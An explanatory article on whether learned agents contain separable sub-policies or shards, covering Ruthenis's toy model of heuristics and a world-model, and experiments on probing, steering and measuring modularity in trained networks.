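# Modularity and shared representations among sub-policies in learned agents

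## What a sub-policy is, and the question of how sub-policies fit together

A learned agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into its next action. In most current agents a neural network computes the policy, and the network often behaves as if it held several smaller policies, each active in different situations. For example, a game-playing agent may head for food when its energy runs low and flee when an enemy comes near. Writers call these smaller policies heuristics, shards or sub-policies, and they disagree about how sub-policies are organised within one network. Training might keep them separate, each with its own way of recognising things and choosing actions, or it might lead them to share one encoding of the surroundings,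 one planning mechanism, and perhaps even an internal forecast of which sub-policy will take over next. The answer affects how much people can learn about the network's decisions by inspecting it.

Nobody designs these arrangements. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that generative AI systems are grown more than they are built, because developers set the conditions and the internal mechanisms emerge. The same is true of an agent that learns from reward. Its developers know the training procedure exactly, but they have to examine the trained agent to find out what the procedure produced.

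### Networks, training and the tools for looking inside

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. An input, such as the pixels of a game screen, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of numbers, adds an offset, applies a simple nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative values with zero) and passes the result on. The numbers in the tables and offsets are the network's weights, which usually stay fixed once training ends. The intermediate results are its activations, which change with every input. A representation is the pattern of activations that encodes a piece of information, such as the position of a door. In an agent with a fixed set of actions, the last layer typically gives the probability of each action $a$ given the observations $o$, written $\pi(a \mid o)$.

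Training starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent. The procedure measures the network's error with a single number, the loss $L$, works out how a tiny change in each weight $w$ would change that number, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In reinforcement learning the loss comes from reward. Roughly, when an action leads to more reward than expected, the update makes that action more probable in similar situations. Each step is local, with no foresight about which overall design would be best, and a good deal of the theorising about sub-policies leans on this fact.

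An interface is a place where one part of a network passes information to another. Two places that can act as interfaces are especially important because many parts of a network write to them and read from them. The first is the recurrent state, a list of numbers that a recurrent network carries from one moment to the next as memory: $z_t = f(z_{t-1}, o_t)$. The second is the residual stream, a list of numbers that a transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps for each position in the text. Each layer reads that list and adds its own contribution: $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$.

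The simplest tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect one piece of information. To build a probe for cats, a researcher records the network's activations on thousands of game screens, labels each screen by whether it shows a cat, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the activations. *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* (2024), a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says this method has changed little since before large language models. A probe can, however, detect information that the network encodes but never uses. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers make causal interventions, in which they change activations or weights, for instance by overwriting the "cat" pattern with the "no cat" pattern, and check whether the behaviour changes. With enough interventions, they can sometimes isolate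 a circuit, the subset of the network's components responsible for one behaviour.

### Sub-policies, options, skills and shards

A sub-policy is a part or mode of a policy that produces a recognisable pattern of behaviour in some situations, and that an experimenter or a change of circumstances can switch on or off separately. The phrase "part or mode" leaves open where in the network the sub-policy is. Two sub-policies might use entirely different weights, or they might be two patterns of activation produced by the same weights.

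An agent in a simulated house might gain reward for catching mice and lose reward when a cat reaches it. Mouse-chasing is a sub-policy if an experimenter can suppress it while the agent still runs from cats. But if every change that impairs the chasing also impairs the running, both behaviors are the same policy acting in different situations.

Sub-policies resemble options, an older and more strictly defined concept from hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a high-level policy picks among lower-level ones. An option is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$, where $I$ is the set of states in which the option may start, $\pi$ is the policy the agent follows while the option runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$. For example, "go to the kitchen" could be an option that starts anywhere in the house and stops at the kitchen door. Even when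 a learning algorithm fills in the three terms, an engineer has explicitly built them into the agent's design, so anyone can look up which option is running. Sub-policies have no such record, so an observer has to infer them after training. A sub-policy may also start gradually, and two can influence the same action at once.

A skill is something the agent can do when the occasion calls for it. A sub-policy also includes the tendency to do it. The distinction is thin, and Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend), tests it in the LessWrong essay *Value Formation* (2022). He asks whether a habit of folding a blanket in a certain way is a small value or just a skill that has no influence on what its owner wants. He first leans towards calling it a skill, but somewhat reluctantly concludes that it is a weak, rudimentary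 value. His reason is that if an agent had a great many habits for winning at chess, someone trying to infer its purpose from them could sensibly conclude that it values winning, and the same reasoning applies to blanket-folding. The question doesn't have to be settled to ask how the parts of a policy fit together, because a blanket-folding routine occupies weights and activations whether it is called a skill or a value.

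"Shard", which comes from a theory of human values by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, implies more than the other terms. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, describes shards as influences on decision-making that past reward events formed and particular contexts activate. For example, when a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, gain weight in later decisions. Calling something a shard is therefore a claim about values and how they arose, while "sub-policy" implies nothing about either. Ruthenis mostly writes "heuristic", and suggests that "shard" may fit better where the units keep adapting while the agent runs, as they do in people. Such units might behave more like traders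 bargaining with each other than like fixed functions.

### Ruthenis's toy model

*Value Formation* describes an agent in an environment $E$, which Ruthenis represents as a causal graph whose nodes stand for quantities and whose arrows show which quantities influence which. The nodes include the agent's observations $O$, its actions $A$, and the reward nodes $R$. On each turn the agent reads the observation nodes and sets the action nodes, the rest of the graph updates, and a function $U$ turns the values of the reward nodes into a single number. An outside process, such as gradient descent or biological evolution, adjusts the agent to raise that number. Ruthenis requires only that this process be unintelligent and greedy, making whatever marginal change improves performance on the next turn.

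Inside the agent is a world-model $M$, its internal encoding of how the environment is and how it will change. This too is a causal graph, and it can hold coarse and fine things side by side, so that "atom" and "spider" are both nodes. The agent uses it to fill in what it cannot observe directly. A heuristic is then a function

$$h: M_s \to A_s$$

where $M_s$ is some subset of the world-model's nodes and $A_s$ some subset of the action nodes. It takes in one part of the agent's picture of the world and returns recommended actions. In the house, one heuristic takes in the nodes about cats and recommends moving away; another takes in the nodes about mice and recommends moving closer. Ruthenis assumes that the collection of heuristics already does much better than chance, securing at least half of the possible reward, say.

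In Ruthenis's account, a unified world-model develops late in training. Early on, an agent has one circuit that has learned what cats look like and another that has learned what mice look like, but no shared knowledge of how animals look. Because the presence of a cat changes the probability that a mouse is nearby, the agent would predict better if it combined the two circuits' information. He argues that training should therefore move the agent towards a single explicit world-model that all its heuristics use.

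Even with pooled knowledge, the agent needs a way to choose what to do when a cat and a mouse are both in the room, so Ruthenis adds a common channel. Each heuristic has an activation strength, a function $D: M_s \to \mathbb{R}$ that measures how strongly it pushes the agent toward its action this turn, and it posts this number to the channel. A rule that he leaves unspecified turns the channel's contents into the agent's behaviour. The strengths share no scale, so one heuristic's might run from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, in which case the first always loses. If the first is cat-avoidance, the agent will chase a mouse past a cat. The channel also lets one heuristic use what another detects. A heuristic for hiding in the cupboard needs some of the features that the cat heuristic already detects, so it can fire whenever the cat heuristic fires, without learning to recognise cats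 separately.

In a complicated enough environment fixed heuristics run out, and at that point Ruthenis supposes that the selection process has produced a general-purpose search. It takes the current world-model $M_t$, a set of nodes $M_s$ and target values $M_G$ for them, and returns the actions that should bring those nodes closest to their targets. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\mathrm{GPS}(M_t, M_s, M_G) = \arg\min_{A} \, \lvert M_s(A) - M_G \rvert$$

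where $M_s(A)$ stands for the values that the world-model predicts if the agent takes actions $A$. With the target "distance to the mouse = 0", the search might find a route through the pantry that no heuristic contains. Because it runs over the model and not over the house, a cat missing from the model will be missing from the plan. Ruthenis does not commit himself on where the search comes from, though he thinks the rule for settling conflicts on the common channel a plausible origin. Nor does he expect it to displace the heuristics at once, since they hold knowledge about what works that the world-model lacks. He expects heuristics to steer it: by supplying the problem it works on, by biasing the way it works, or by overriding the action it recommends.

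The selection process kept the mouse heuristic because chasing mice raised the reward, but the agent's network contains only the mapping from mouse-nodes to movements, not the reason for it. Ruthenis proposes to summarise such a heuristic by a proxy objective $P = \langle x_i, d_i \rangle$, which pairs a world-model node $x_i$ with the value $d_i$ towards which the heuristic pushes it. For the mouse heuristic, $x_i$ would be the distance to the mouse and $d_i$ would be zero, with no reference to reward.

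All of this rests on plausibility arguments, without experimental evidence. Ruthenis's list of remaining work includes proving that the world-model would become unified, that "heuristic" is a meaningful unit, and that heuristics are under no pressure to become internally intelligible. He nonetheless asserts the last of these as part of his model. Beyond the world-model and the common channel, he sees nothing in training that would give heuristics a consistent format or attach summaries of how they work to them, so the cat circuit and the mouse circuit would each work in its own way.

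A long reply under the essay, apparently by Alex Turner, the co-author of shard theory, disputes this with three claims. The first is that heuristics should have a somewhat consistent format. The second is that, under some pressures towards simplicity, they may reuse each other's deliberative machinery, the internal computation that compares possible futures before the agent acts. The third is that an agent that learns to predict its future observations together with part of its own recurrent state would presumably learn to predict when its own heuristics will fire. Any one of these claims could be true of an agent without the others. For instance, the cat and mouse heuristics might write to the channel in the same code but compute their recommendations entirely separately.

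### Messages, mechanism and goal

Transparency is the degree to which someone with access to an agent's weights and activations can tell what it will do, how it decides, and what it aims at. An agent can be transparent in one of these respects but not the others.

One question is whether an observer can read the messages, which in the house agent are the contents of the world-model and the numbers on the common channel. An observer who has decoded the channel and knows the rule for settling conflicts can predict what the agent will do next from seeing mouse-chasing at 400 and cat-avoidance at 8. If every heuristic uses the same format, one decoder works for all of them.

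Reading the mechanism means knowing which features of the scene went into the 400 and whether a reflex or a comparison of possible futures produced it. Ruthenis distinguishes this from reading the messages in a follow-up essay, *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*. He expects parts of a network that work together to settle on consistently formatted messages, but he sees no pressure on shards to share an internal structure. He compares the problem to reading unknown computer programs. An analyst can read every program written in one unfamiliar language after working out that language, but has to start almost from nothing with each program if they are scraps of machine code, altered at random until each happened to work. Ruthenis thinks the insides of shards resemble the random scraps.

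The goal is what the agent's behaviour is directed at, and an observer may follow every step of the mechanism without finding it. For example, someone can fully understand a chess program's search without knowing whether its owner has set it to win or to lose, because the target is an input to the search. The same is true of $M_G$ in the toy model. A plain heuristic is harder in a different way, because it stores no target to look up. The observer has to infer the proxy from what the heuristic reliably brings about, but as long as every mouse the agent catches also brings a reward, an agent that is after mice will behave the same as one that is after reward.

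## Finding sub-policies inside trained networks

Dividing an agent's behaviour into pieces doesn't show that its network has matching parts. One observer of the house agent might sort its movements into mouse-chasing, cat-avoidance and wandering, while another might sort the same movements by room or time of day. At least two arrangements without matching parts would produce similar behaviour. The network might be one tangled circuit, in which every reward during training slightly adjusted everything at once. Or it might have separate detectors for situations, such as the presence of a cat or a mouse, that all feed a single mechanism for choosing actions.

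In 2022, when the argument about shards began, there was very little evidence for choosing between these possibilities. Researchers had looked closely at an image classifier, where each layer's features drew on a great many features in the layer below, and at language models, where they had isolated a few fairly independent circuits. But shard theory made an empirical claim about networks that had learned from reward to choose actions, and it was fair to object that hardly anyone had looked inside a reasonably large one.

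### Three tests for a sub-policy

Someone who claims to have found a sub-policy should be able to decode from the activations whether it is running, switch it on by changing the activations, and recombine it with other sub-policies in an order that never occurred in training.

Decoding is the easiest of these tests but gives the weakest evidence, since a probe for the house agent's mouse-chasing mode may only be detecting the mouse on the screen. Intervention gives better evidence, but a strong enough intervention can make the network behave in ways it never would by itself. Recombination distinguishes a reusable unit from a fragment of a longer routine. If the agent can go to the pantry only after visiting the kitchen, because it always visited them in that order during training, then "go to the pantry" is the end of one memorised route and not a reusable unit.

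None of the three tests shows whether sub-policies use separate weights, which is a question with its own measures.

### Early evidence from robots and mazes

Neuroscientists have long stimulated points in the motor cortex of monkeys to see which movement follows. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), Li, Peng and colleagues did something similar with simulated robots and cars. They ran each trained controller for a few episodes and recorded every unit's activation alongside physical quantities such as speed, height and turning rate. They converted the recordings into frequency spectra, picked the unit whose spectrum best matched each quantity, and overwrote that unit's output while the robot was moving. This made a two-legged robot that had only learned to move forward crouch, jump or do a backflip, and a person at a keyboard could trigger these movements in sequence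 to get it through an obstacle course. A four-legged robot that could not sense obstacles travelled an average distance of 16.94 among them with this kind of steering and 6.55 without it. A robot trained on that course with vision travelled 18.64.

The backflip is weak evidence for a sub-policy. The robot was learning to move forward, which didn't require backflips, and it would presumably never do one unless a person overwrote its units. A sub-policy has to be active in some of the situations the agent ordinarily meets, so steering and speed control are better candidates. In the driving task, Li and colleagues found that one unit's activity matched the car's speed more and more closely during training, while the car's success rate rose.

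Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a larger network, with 3.5 million parameters, that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 corner. When it is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner fork, three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would is right 71.4% of the time. So the choice depends partly on the situation, as one would expect of two sub-policies. A single policy that weighs distances could show the same pattern.

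They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze, and they identified eleven by eye that tracked the cheese. Across 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. This changed the agent's most probable action at the fork in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. In many mazes, they could redirect the agent by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. This worked less well for squares far from the usual path to the top-right corner, and moving the real cheese was still more effective than editing all eleven channels, so the network probably has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find.

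The researchers could also often make the agent ignore the cheese by recording its activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracting the difference while the agent was running. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner drew the agent towards the corner, and making both changes at once produced both effects, which surprised the researchers. But adding the cheese difference did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner.

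These results show that the network encodes the position of the cheese and uses it. They are weaker evidence for a cheese-seeking sub-policy, because subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. A network with separate detectors and one shared mechanism for choosing actions would respond the same way. The experiment also did not test the agent on pursuing its two goals in a new order.

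### Subgoals in a network trained to predict actions

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) came much closer to meeting all three tests in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They built tasks from known parts, trained networks without giving them information about those parts, and then looked for the parts in the networks' activations.

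In the simpler task, an agent on a 7×7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells has to step on the colours in a particular order. Stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode. The colours come in four fixed pairs (0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7), and visiting one pair counts as a subgoal. The harder task uses a simulated four-legged robot, called the ant, on a 4×4 grid with four colours, each of which is a separate subgoal. The network has to set the force at eight joints at every moment, so reaching one colour takes a long series of small movements.

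Expert agents produced the training data. For the grid, the researchers calculated shortest routes. For the ant, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and gave it hints about which direction to go. They then trained a transformer on the grid recordings, and another kind of sequence model on the ant recordings, to predict what the expert would do next. The recordings contained no rewards and no mention of goals. The loss was

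$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t} \left[ -\ln p_\theta(a_t \mid o_{1:t}) - \lambda \ln p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}) \right]$$

where $o_{1:t}$ is everything observed so far, $a_t$ is the expert's next action, and $\lambda$ sets how much the model must also predict the next observation. Some training on observations helped subgoals to form. With very little of it, some models failed to develop usable ones at all, although Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this is peculiar to their environment.

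Linear probes were trained at each layer of the grid-world transformer to test whether the subgoals could be decoded. Accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with roughly 25% for guessing among four subgoals. Accuracy was modest at least partly because an agent's goal is not always evident early on, since its first few steps towards red may also be its first few steps towards green. Consistent with this, the probes assigned higher probability to the correct subgoal as the agent moved. Decoding stayed strong up to the final layer, though it weakened somewhat near the output in models that had trained for a long time.

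For the intervention, the researchers froze the model's weights and inserted a small controller between two layers. Writing $e$ for the residual stream at that point, the controller changes it by

$$e \leftarrow e + U e$$

where $U$ is a matrix, a different one for each subgoal. They trained each matrix on expert behaviour labelled with the subgoal, and then turned the matrices on and off by hand. In the grid world they also limited $U$ to rank 16, which leaves a matrix of this size with only about 8,000 free numbers. A fixed linear change of that kind can hardly work out a route around a wall or coordinate eight joints by itself. Most of the skill must therefore already be in the frozen model, and the controller only has to select which goal the model pursues.

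The controller worked best near the middle of the network, even though the subgoal remained readable through the last layer. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the layers after the middle gradually turn the subgoal into an immediate action. Changing the subgoal late in that process has less effect because much of the action has already been worked out. A probe at the last layer can therefore identify the subgoal accurately and still be a poor guide to where to intervene.

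Every training task in the grid world strung together three pairs of colours, such as 0-1-4-5-2-3. The recombination test used the sequence 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-0-1-2-3, which is twice as long, and none of its five transitions between pairs occurs in any training task. The transitions in the ant's test sequence, 0-1-2-3, are all unfamiliar too. When the researchers switched on the right controllers in the right order, the frozen models completed these sequences with what they describe as a high success rate. Without controllers, a model sampling its own actions had roughly a one in a million chance of completing them.

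### Finding the subgoals without labels

In the experiments so far, people who knew the subgoals had labelled the data and operated the controllers. The labels may have imposed a division that the network did not have. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore built a second network, the metacontroller, which had to learn from unlabelled behaviour both the controllers and when to use them.

At each moment the metacontroller proposes a code $\tilde{c}_t$, a list of eight numbers, and a switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines whether the proposal replaces the code already in use:

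$$c_t = \beta_t \, \tilde{c}_t + (1 - \beta_t) \, c_{t-1}$$

When $\beta_t$ is near 0 the old code stays in force, and when it is near 1 the new one takes over. A further component turns the code into a matrix $U_t$, which acts on the frozen model's residual stream as before. During training the metacontroller has access to the whole recording, including what the agent does later, because an agent's goal at one moment often becomes clear only from where it ends up. Its loss rewards accurate prediction of the expert's actions and penalises codes that carry a lot of information:

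$$L(\phi) = \sum_t \left[ -\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, c_{1:t}) + \alpha \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left( \mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I) \right) \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)$ is the bell-shaped distribution from which the metacontroller draws its proposal, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far that distribution is from a standard one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

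The switch stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to near 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal, even though nothing in this loss requires switching to be rare or abrupt. The researchers describe the resulting division of the ant's behaviour as essentially perfect.

The codes themselves were less reliable. The researchers collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a given colour, and forced them on the model partway through runs in new layouts. This raised the ant's success in reaching the chosen colour from 23% to 36%. For a transition that never occurred in training, going to colour 1 straight after colour 0, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes clearly affect the ant's behaviour, but it still failed in most attempts, perhaps partly because the codes came from random draws in other layouts.

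They worked much better once a learning algorithm could choose among them. In what Kobayashi and colleagues call internal reinforcement learning, the algorithm picks a code, the frozen model acts on it until the switch fires, and the algorithm then picks another. Reward arrives only if the agent completes the entire sequence. This method reached a high success rate on the test tasks, while ordinary reinforcement learning on individual actions, starting from the same pretrained model, had learned nothing useful after a million episodes. (For the ant, the published rates are relative to the expert, which itself completed only 70% of the test runs.)

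The metacontroller's success with a frozen base model suggests that pretraining had already organised the model's activations around subgoals. The best evidence that the metacontroller did not create these subgoals itself comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained the base model's weights along with the metacontroller's. The switching pattern then mostly collapsed into a single switch at the start of each sequence, and internal reinforcement learning failed. If the metacontroller could invent subgoals by itself, freezing the base model should not have mattered so much.

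But the researchers had designed the tasks as sequences of subgoals, in which the experts visited coloured cells one after another. The result therefore shows that a network can recover a hidden structure in behaviour it learns to predict. It doesn't show that networks develop sub-policies when the behaviour has no such clean divisions. Discovering the subgoals also required nearly optimal demonstrations, although the base model tolerated noisy ones.

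### When the analyst supplies the parts

Some researchers use the word "policy" for parts of a network that would not pass these tests. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, argue that a language model secretly contains many internal policies, one at each layer. A language model normally turns its final residual stream into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) by multiplying it by a matrix $E_u$ and rescaling the result so that it sums to one. Tan and colleagues do the same at every earlier layer:

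$$\pi^l = \mathrm{softmax}(H^l E_u^{\top})$$

where $H^l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$. They found that these distributions are spread over many tokens in early layers and concentrate on very few by the end. In the Qwen models the narrowing was gradual, while in the Llama models it came abruptly in the last three layers.

They also tried training one of these readouts directly. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, they used reward to train the readout at layer 6 for 30 steps before training the whole model in the usual way. The average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 58.51, against 55.08 for the usual training alone. With 50 steps at layer 6 the score fell to 42.11, and with 70 it fell to 9.89. Starting at layer 26 or 35 worked almost as well as layer 6 in this model, but in the larger Qwen3-8B the choice of layer made a big difference.

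The intermediate readouts can be useful for training, but they are better described as successive drafts of one decision than as sub-policies. The formula turns any list of numbers of the right length, even a random one, into a probability distribution, so we learn nothing about layer 6 from the fact that it yields one. Training the readout changes the model, but Tan and colleagues did not use it to switch on a recognisable behaviour or to combine behaviours in a new order. The layers also are not alternatives in the way that chasing and fleeing are, because layer 7 starts from layer 6's output and every layer contributes to every token.

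A harder case comes from Alikhasi and Lelis (2024), in *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, who cut small networks into pieces and put the pieces to good use. Their method relies on the fact that a common type of artificial neuron either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Once an analyst fixes which neurons are off and which are on, the rest of the calculation is a simple linear function. One of their examples has two inputs, two such neurons and one output, the probability of taking one of two actions:

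$$\sigma(-r_1 + r_2 + 1), \quad r_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2 + 1), \quad r_2 = \max(0,\, -2x_1 - x_2 + 1)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Holding the first neuron on and the second off gives the simpler policy $\sigma(-2x_1 - x_2)$. Holding both off gives $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73, whatever the input. Alikhasi and Lelis count each such simplification as a sub-policy, including those that fix only some of the neurons. A network with $d$ neurons in one hidden layer has

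$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{d}{i} 2^i = 3^d$$

of them, which comes to 9 for two neurons and 59,049 for ten.

Running a sub-policy in a loop for a fixed number of steps turns it into an option. The method then keeps the options that would make an agent choosing at random more likely to find successful routes in tasks the trained agent has already mastered. Each extra option adds a choice at every decision but may reduce the number of decisions. In a maze of four rooms, one option cut the agent's decisions from 39 to 10. If the agent had three basic actions and only this option, the number of possible sequences of choices would fall from $3^{39}$, about four billion billion, to $4^{10}$, about a million.

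The options that Alikhasi and Lelis extracted from agents trained on small grids with a single wall transferred well to new agents in the much larger four-room mazes. In the hardest maze, where the start and goal were in non-adjacent rooms, only the agents with these options learned the best route. Looping the original policies whole did not work as well.

They conclude that options can occur naturally in networks that nobody trained to have them. The pieces pass the recombination test, since new agents call them in new orders, and the analyst can switch one on by fixing the relevant neurons. But the original agent may never have used them. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron is off only when $2x_1 + x_2$ is at most $-1$, and the second is off only when it is at least 1, so no input can turn both off. The sub-policy that always returns 0.73 needs both to be off, so the network never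 runs it unless the analyst intervenes. The analyst also supplies the loop and its length, and the selection procedure picks the few useful pieces from a vast number of useless ones, so the options depend on the extraction method as well as on the trained network.

The metacontroller is also an addition to the network, so it differs from Alikhasi and Lelis's method only in degree. In its favour, its switches lined up with subgoals that the recorded agents were pursuing, even though it was not given the points where those subgoals began or ended.

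### What the evidence still lacks

The objection of 2022 no longer holds in its original form. Researchers have now intervened on several networks that learned from reward, including the maze-solver and agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the Sokoban agents, they found planning routines that unfold over several steps. The experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues best fits the idea of a sub-policy, but it used small models of six or eight layers that learned by copying experts, and they leave larger models to future work. Tan and colleagues trained far bigger language models with reward, up to eight billion parameters, but it is unclear from the layer readouts whether those models contain sub-policies. Answering the objection in full would require someone to decode, switch on and recombine the parts found in a large network trained by reward on tasks that nobody had built out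 of subgoals.

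## Modularity: what it means, how it is measured and what produces it

An experimenter who can switch mouse-chasing on and off still doesn't know whether a region of the network is used only for that behavior. Researchers usually call a network modular when its parts are separate in this way, but they use the word for at least three different properties.

Structural modularity means that units within a group have dense connections to each other and sparse connections to the rest of the network. Functional specialisation means that a part of the network matters for one task and little for others. Researchers establish this by removing the part and checking which tasks the network then performs worse on. An agent has informational modularity if its memory keeps the distinctions that each separate block of tasks requires, wherever in the network they are stored.

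The house agent could have any one of these and lack the other two. It would have only structural modularity if its network consisted of two densely wired halves with few connections between them, but both halves responded to cats and mice alike and neither remembered a cat that had left the screen. It would have only functional specialisation if it were just as forgetful and every unit connected to every other, but a few scattered weights mattered for escaping cats and for nothing else. Its memory would be modular only in the informational sense, and nothing else about it would be modular, if it remembered where both the cat and the mouse went but encoded the two facts in the same mixed set of units, on which every task depended.

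### Measuring the wiring

The standard measure of structural modularity, $Q$, comes from the physicist Mark Newman. It treats a network as points and lines, sorts the points into groups, and compares the share of lines inside the groups with the share one would expect if someone rewired the lines at random, leaving each point with as many lines as before:

$$Q = \sum_{c} \left[ \frac{L_c}{L} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2L} \right)^2 \right]$$

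Here $L$ is the number of lines in the network, $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of line ends at the points of group $c$.

Take two triangles with one line joining a corner of the first to a corner of the second. There are 7 lines and so 14 line ends. Each triangle has 3 lines inside it and 7 line ends (two corners with two each, and one with three), so

$$Q = 2 \left[ \frac{3}{7} - \left( \frac{7}{14} \right)^2 \right] \approx 0.36$$

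Without the joining line, $Q$ would be 0.5, the maximum for two equal groups. The score also depends on how the analyst groups the points. Moving one of the joined corners into the other triangle's group lowers $Q$ to 0.12, and putting all six points in one group gives 0.

A thorough search can find a division with a positive $Q$ even in a random network, so a trained network's score is weak evidence of modularity by itself. This version of $Q$ also counts connections without considering their strengths. In an ordinary layered network, nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so any modular structure has to be in those strengths.

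Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, dealt with both difficulties. They treated each neuron as a point and gave each connection a strength equal to the absolute value of its weight. An algorithm then divided the neurons into $k$ groups, usually 12, looking for a low value of

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the connections leading out of group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all the connections at its neurons, with each internal connection counted at both ends. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it, averaged over the groups. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and divided each shuffled network in the same way. A trained network that beats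 its shuffled copies owes its groups to the arrangement of its weights, and not just to having a few large weights and many small ones.

Fully connected networks trained to classify images were reliably easier to divide into groups than 98% of their shuffled copies, unless the training included a penalty on large weights. Six large models trained on the ImageNet photo collection did as well or better. But the differences were small. Filan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout, which silences random units during training, and deleted 90% of the weights. When they divided these networks into four groups, the n-cut averaged 1.84, against 2.04 for the shuffled copies. This means that about 46% of a group's connection strength led outside it, compared with 51% in the shuffled copies. Without dropout, the figures were 50% and 51%. With only two groups, none of the networks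 trained on digits or pictures of clothing was significantly easier to divide than its shuffled copies.

Training leaves some modular structure in the connections of image classifiers, but the parts are far from isolated from one another. Filan and colleagues did not test agents that choose actions.

### Finding out what the parts do

The weight graph has no labels, so a group of strongly connected neurons might do one job, several jobs, or a fraction of one. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from the job and looked for the weights. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and then picked one subtask. For every weight $w_i$ they introduced an adjustable number $l_i$, and on each pass the network kept that weight with probability $\sigma(l_i)$ and otherwise replaced it with zero. They trained these numbers on the subtask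 alone, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{subtask}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

The second term pushes every weight towards removal, so only the weights that the subtask needs should remain. The result is a mask, which lists the weights to keep. Inverting the mask removes those weights instead, which shows whether the rest of the network can function without them.

In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers (keeping only the last two digits of the answer), with an extra input indicating which to perform. Both operations used the same input and output units. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped a good deal in the first and last layers but less in between. Some functional specialisation had therefore appeared in a network with no structural divisions, although Csordás and colleagues doubt it was enough to protect one operation from changes to the other.

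In another experiment, networks had to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output units for each sum. The networks learned two separate adders, although one could have served for both sums. In a plain feedforward network, removing the weights needed for the first sum lowered accuracy on that sum to 20% and left accuracy on the second at 94%. In a recurrent network, accuracy was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second. Weight sharing between two tasks depended more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same calculation.

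Learning a mask is a form of training, and researchers have found masks that make even a random network perform well. A part that works when isolated by a mask is therefore not necessarily a part that the original network used. The same is true of the options that Alikhasi and Lelis cut out of small agents. Inverted masks provide better evidence because they test what the network loses when that part is removed.

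Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested directly whether structural modules take on separate roles. They built networks from two densely connected halves of 100 neurons, and varied the fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them. Each half saw a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they were both odd, both even, or one of each. The halves therefore needed to exchange very little: a single bit from each, saying whether its digit was odd. For this design,

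$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

They measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained the output of one half, through a bottleneck of five neurons, to name either its own digit or the other half's. They trained masks that kept 5% of the weights, and counted how many of the surviving weights fell in each half. And they measured how similar a half's activity stayed when its own digit was the same but the other digit changed. For a half $n$, each measure gives a score $M_{\text{own}}$ for its own digit and $M_{\text{other}}$ for the other one, and specialisation is

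$$\frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}}$$

which is 1 for complete specialisation and 0 for none.

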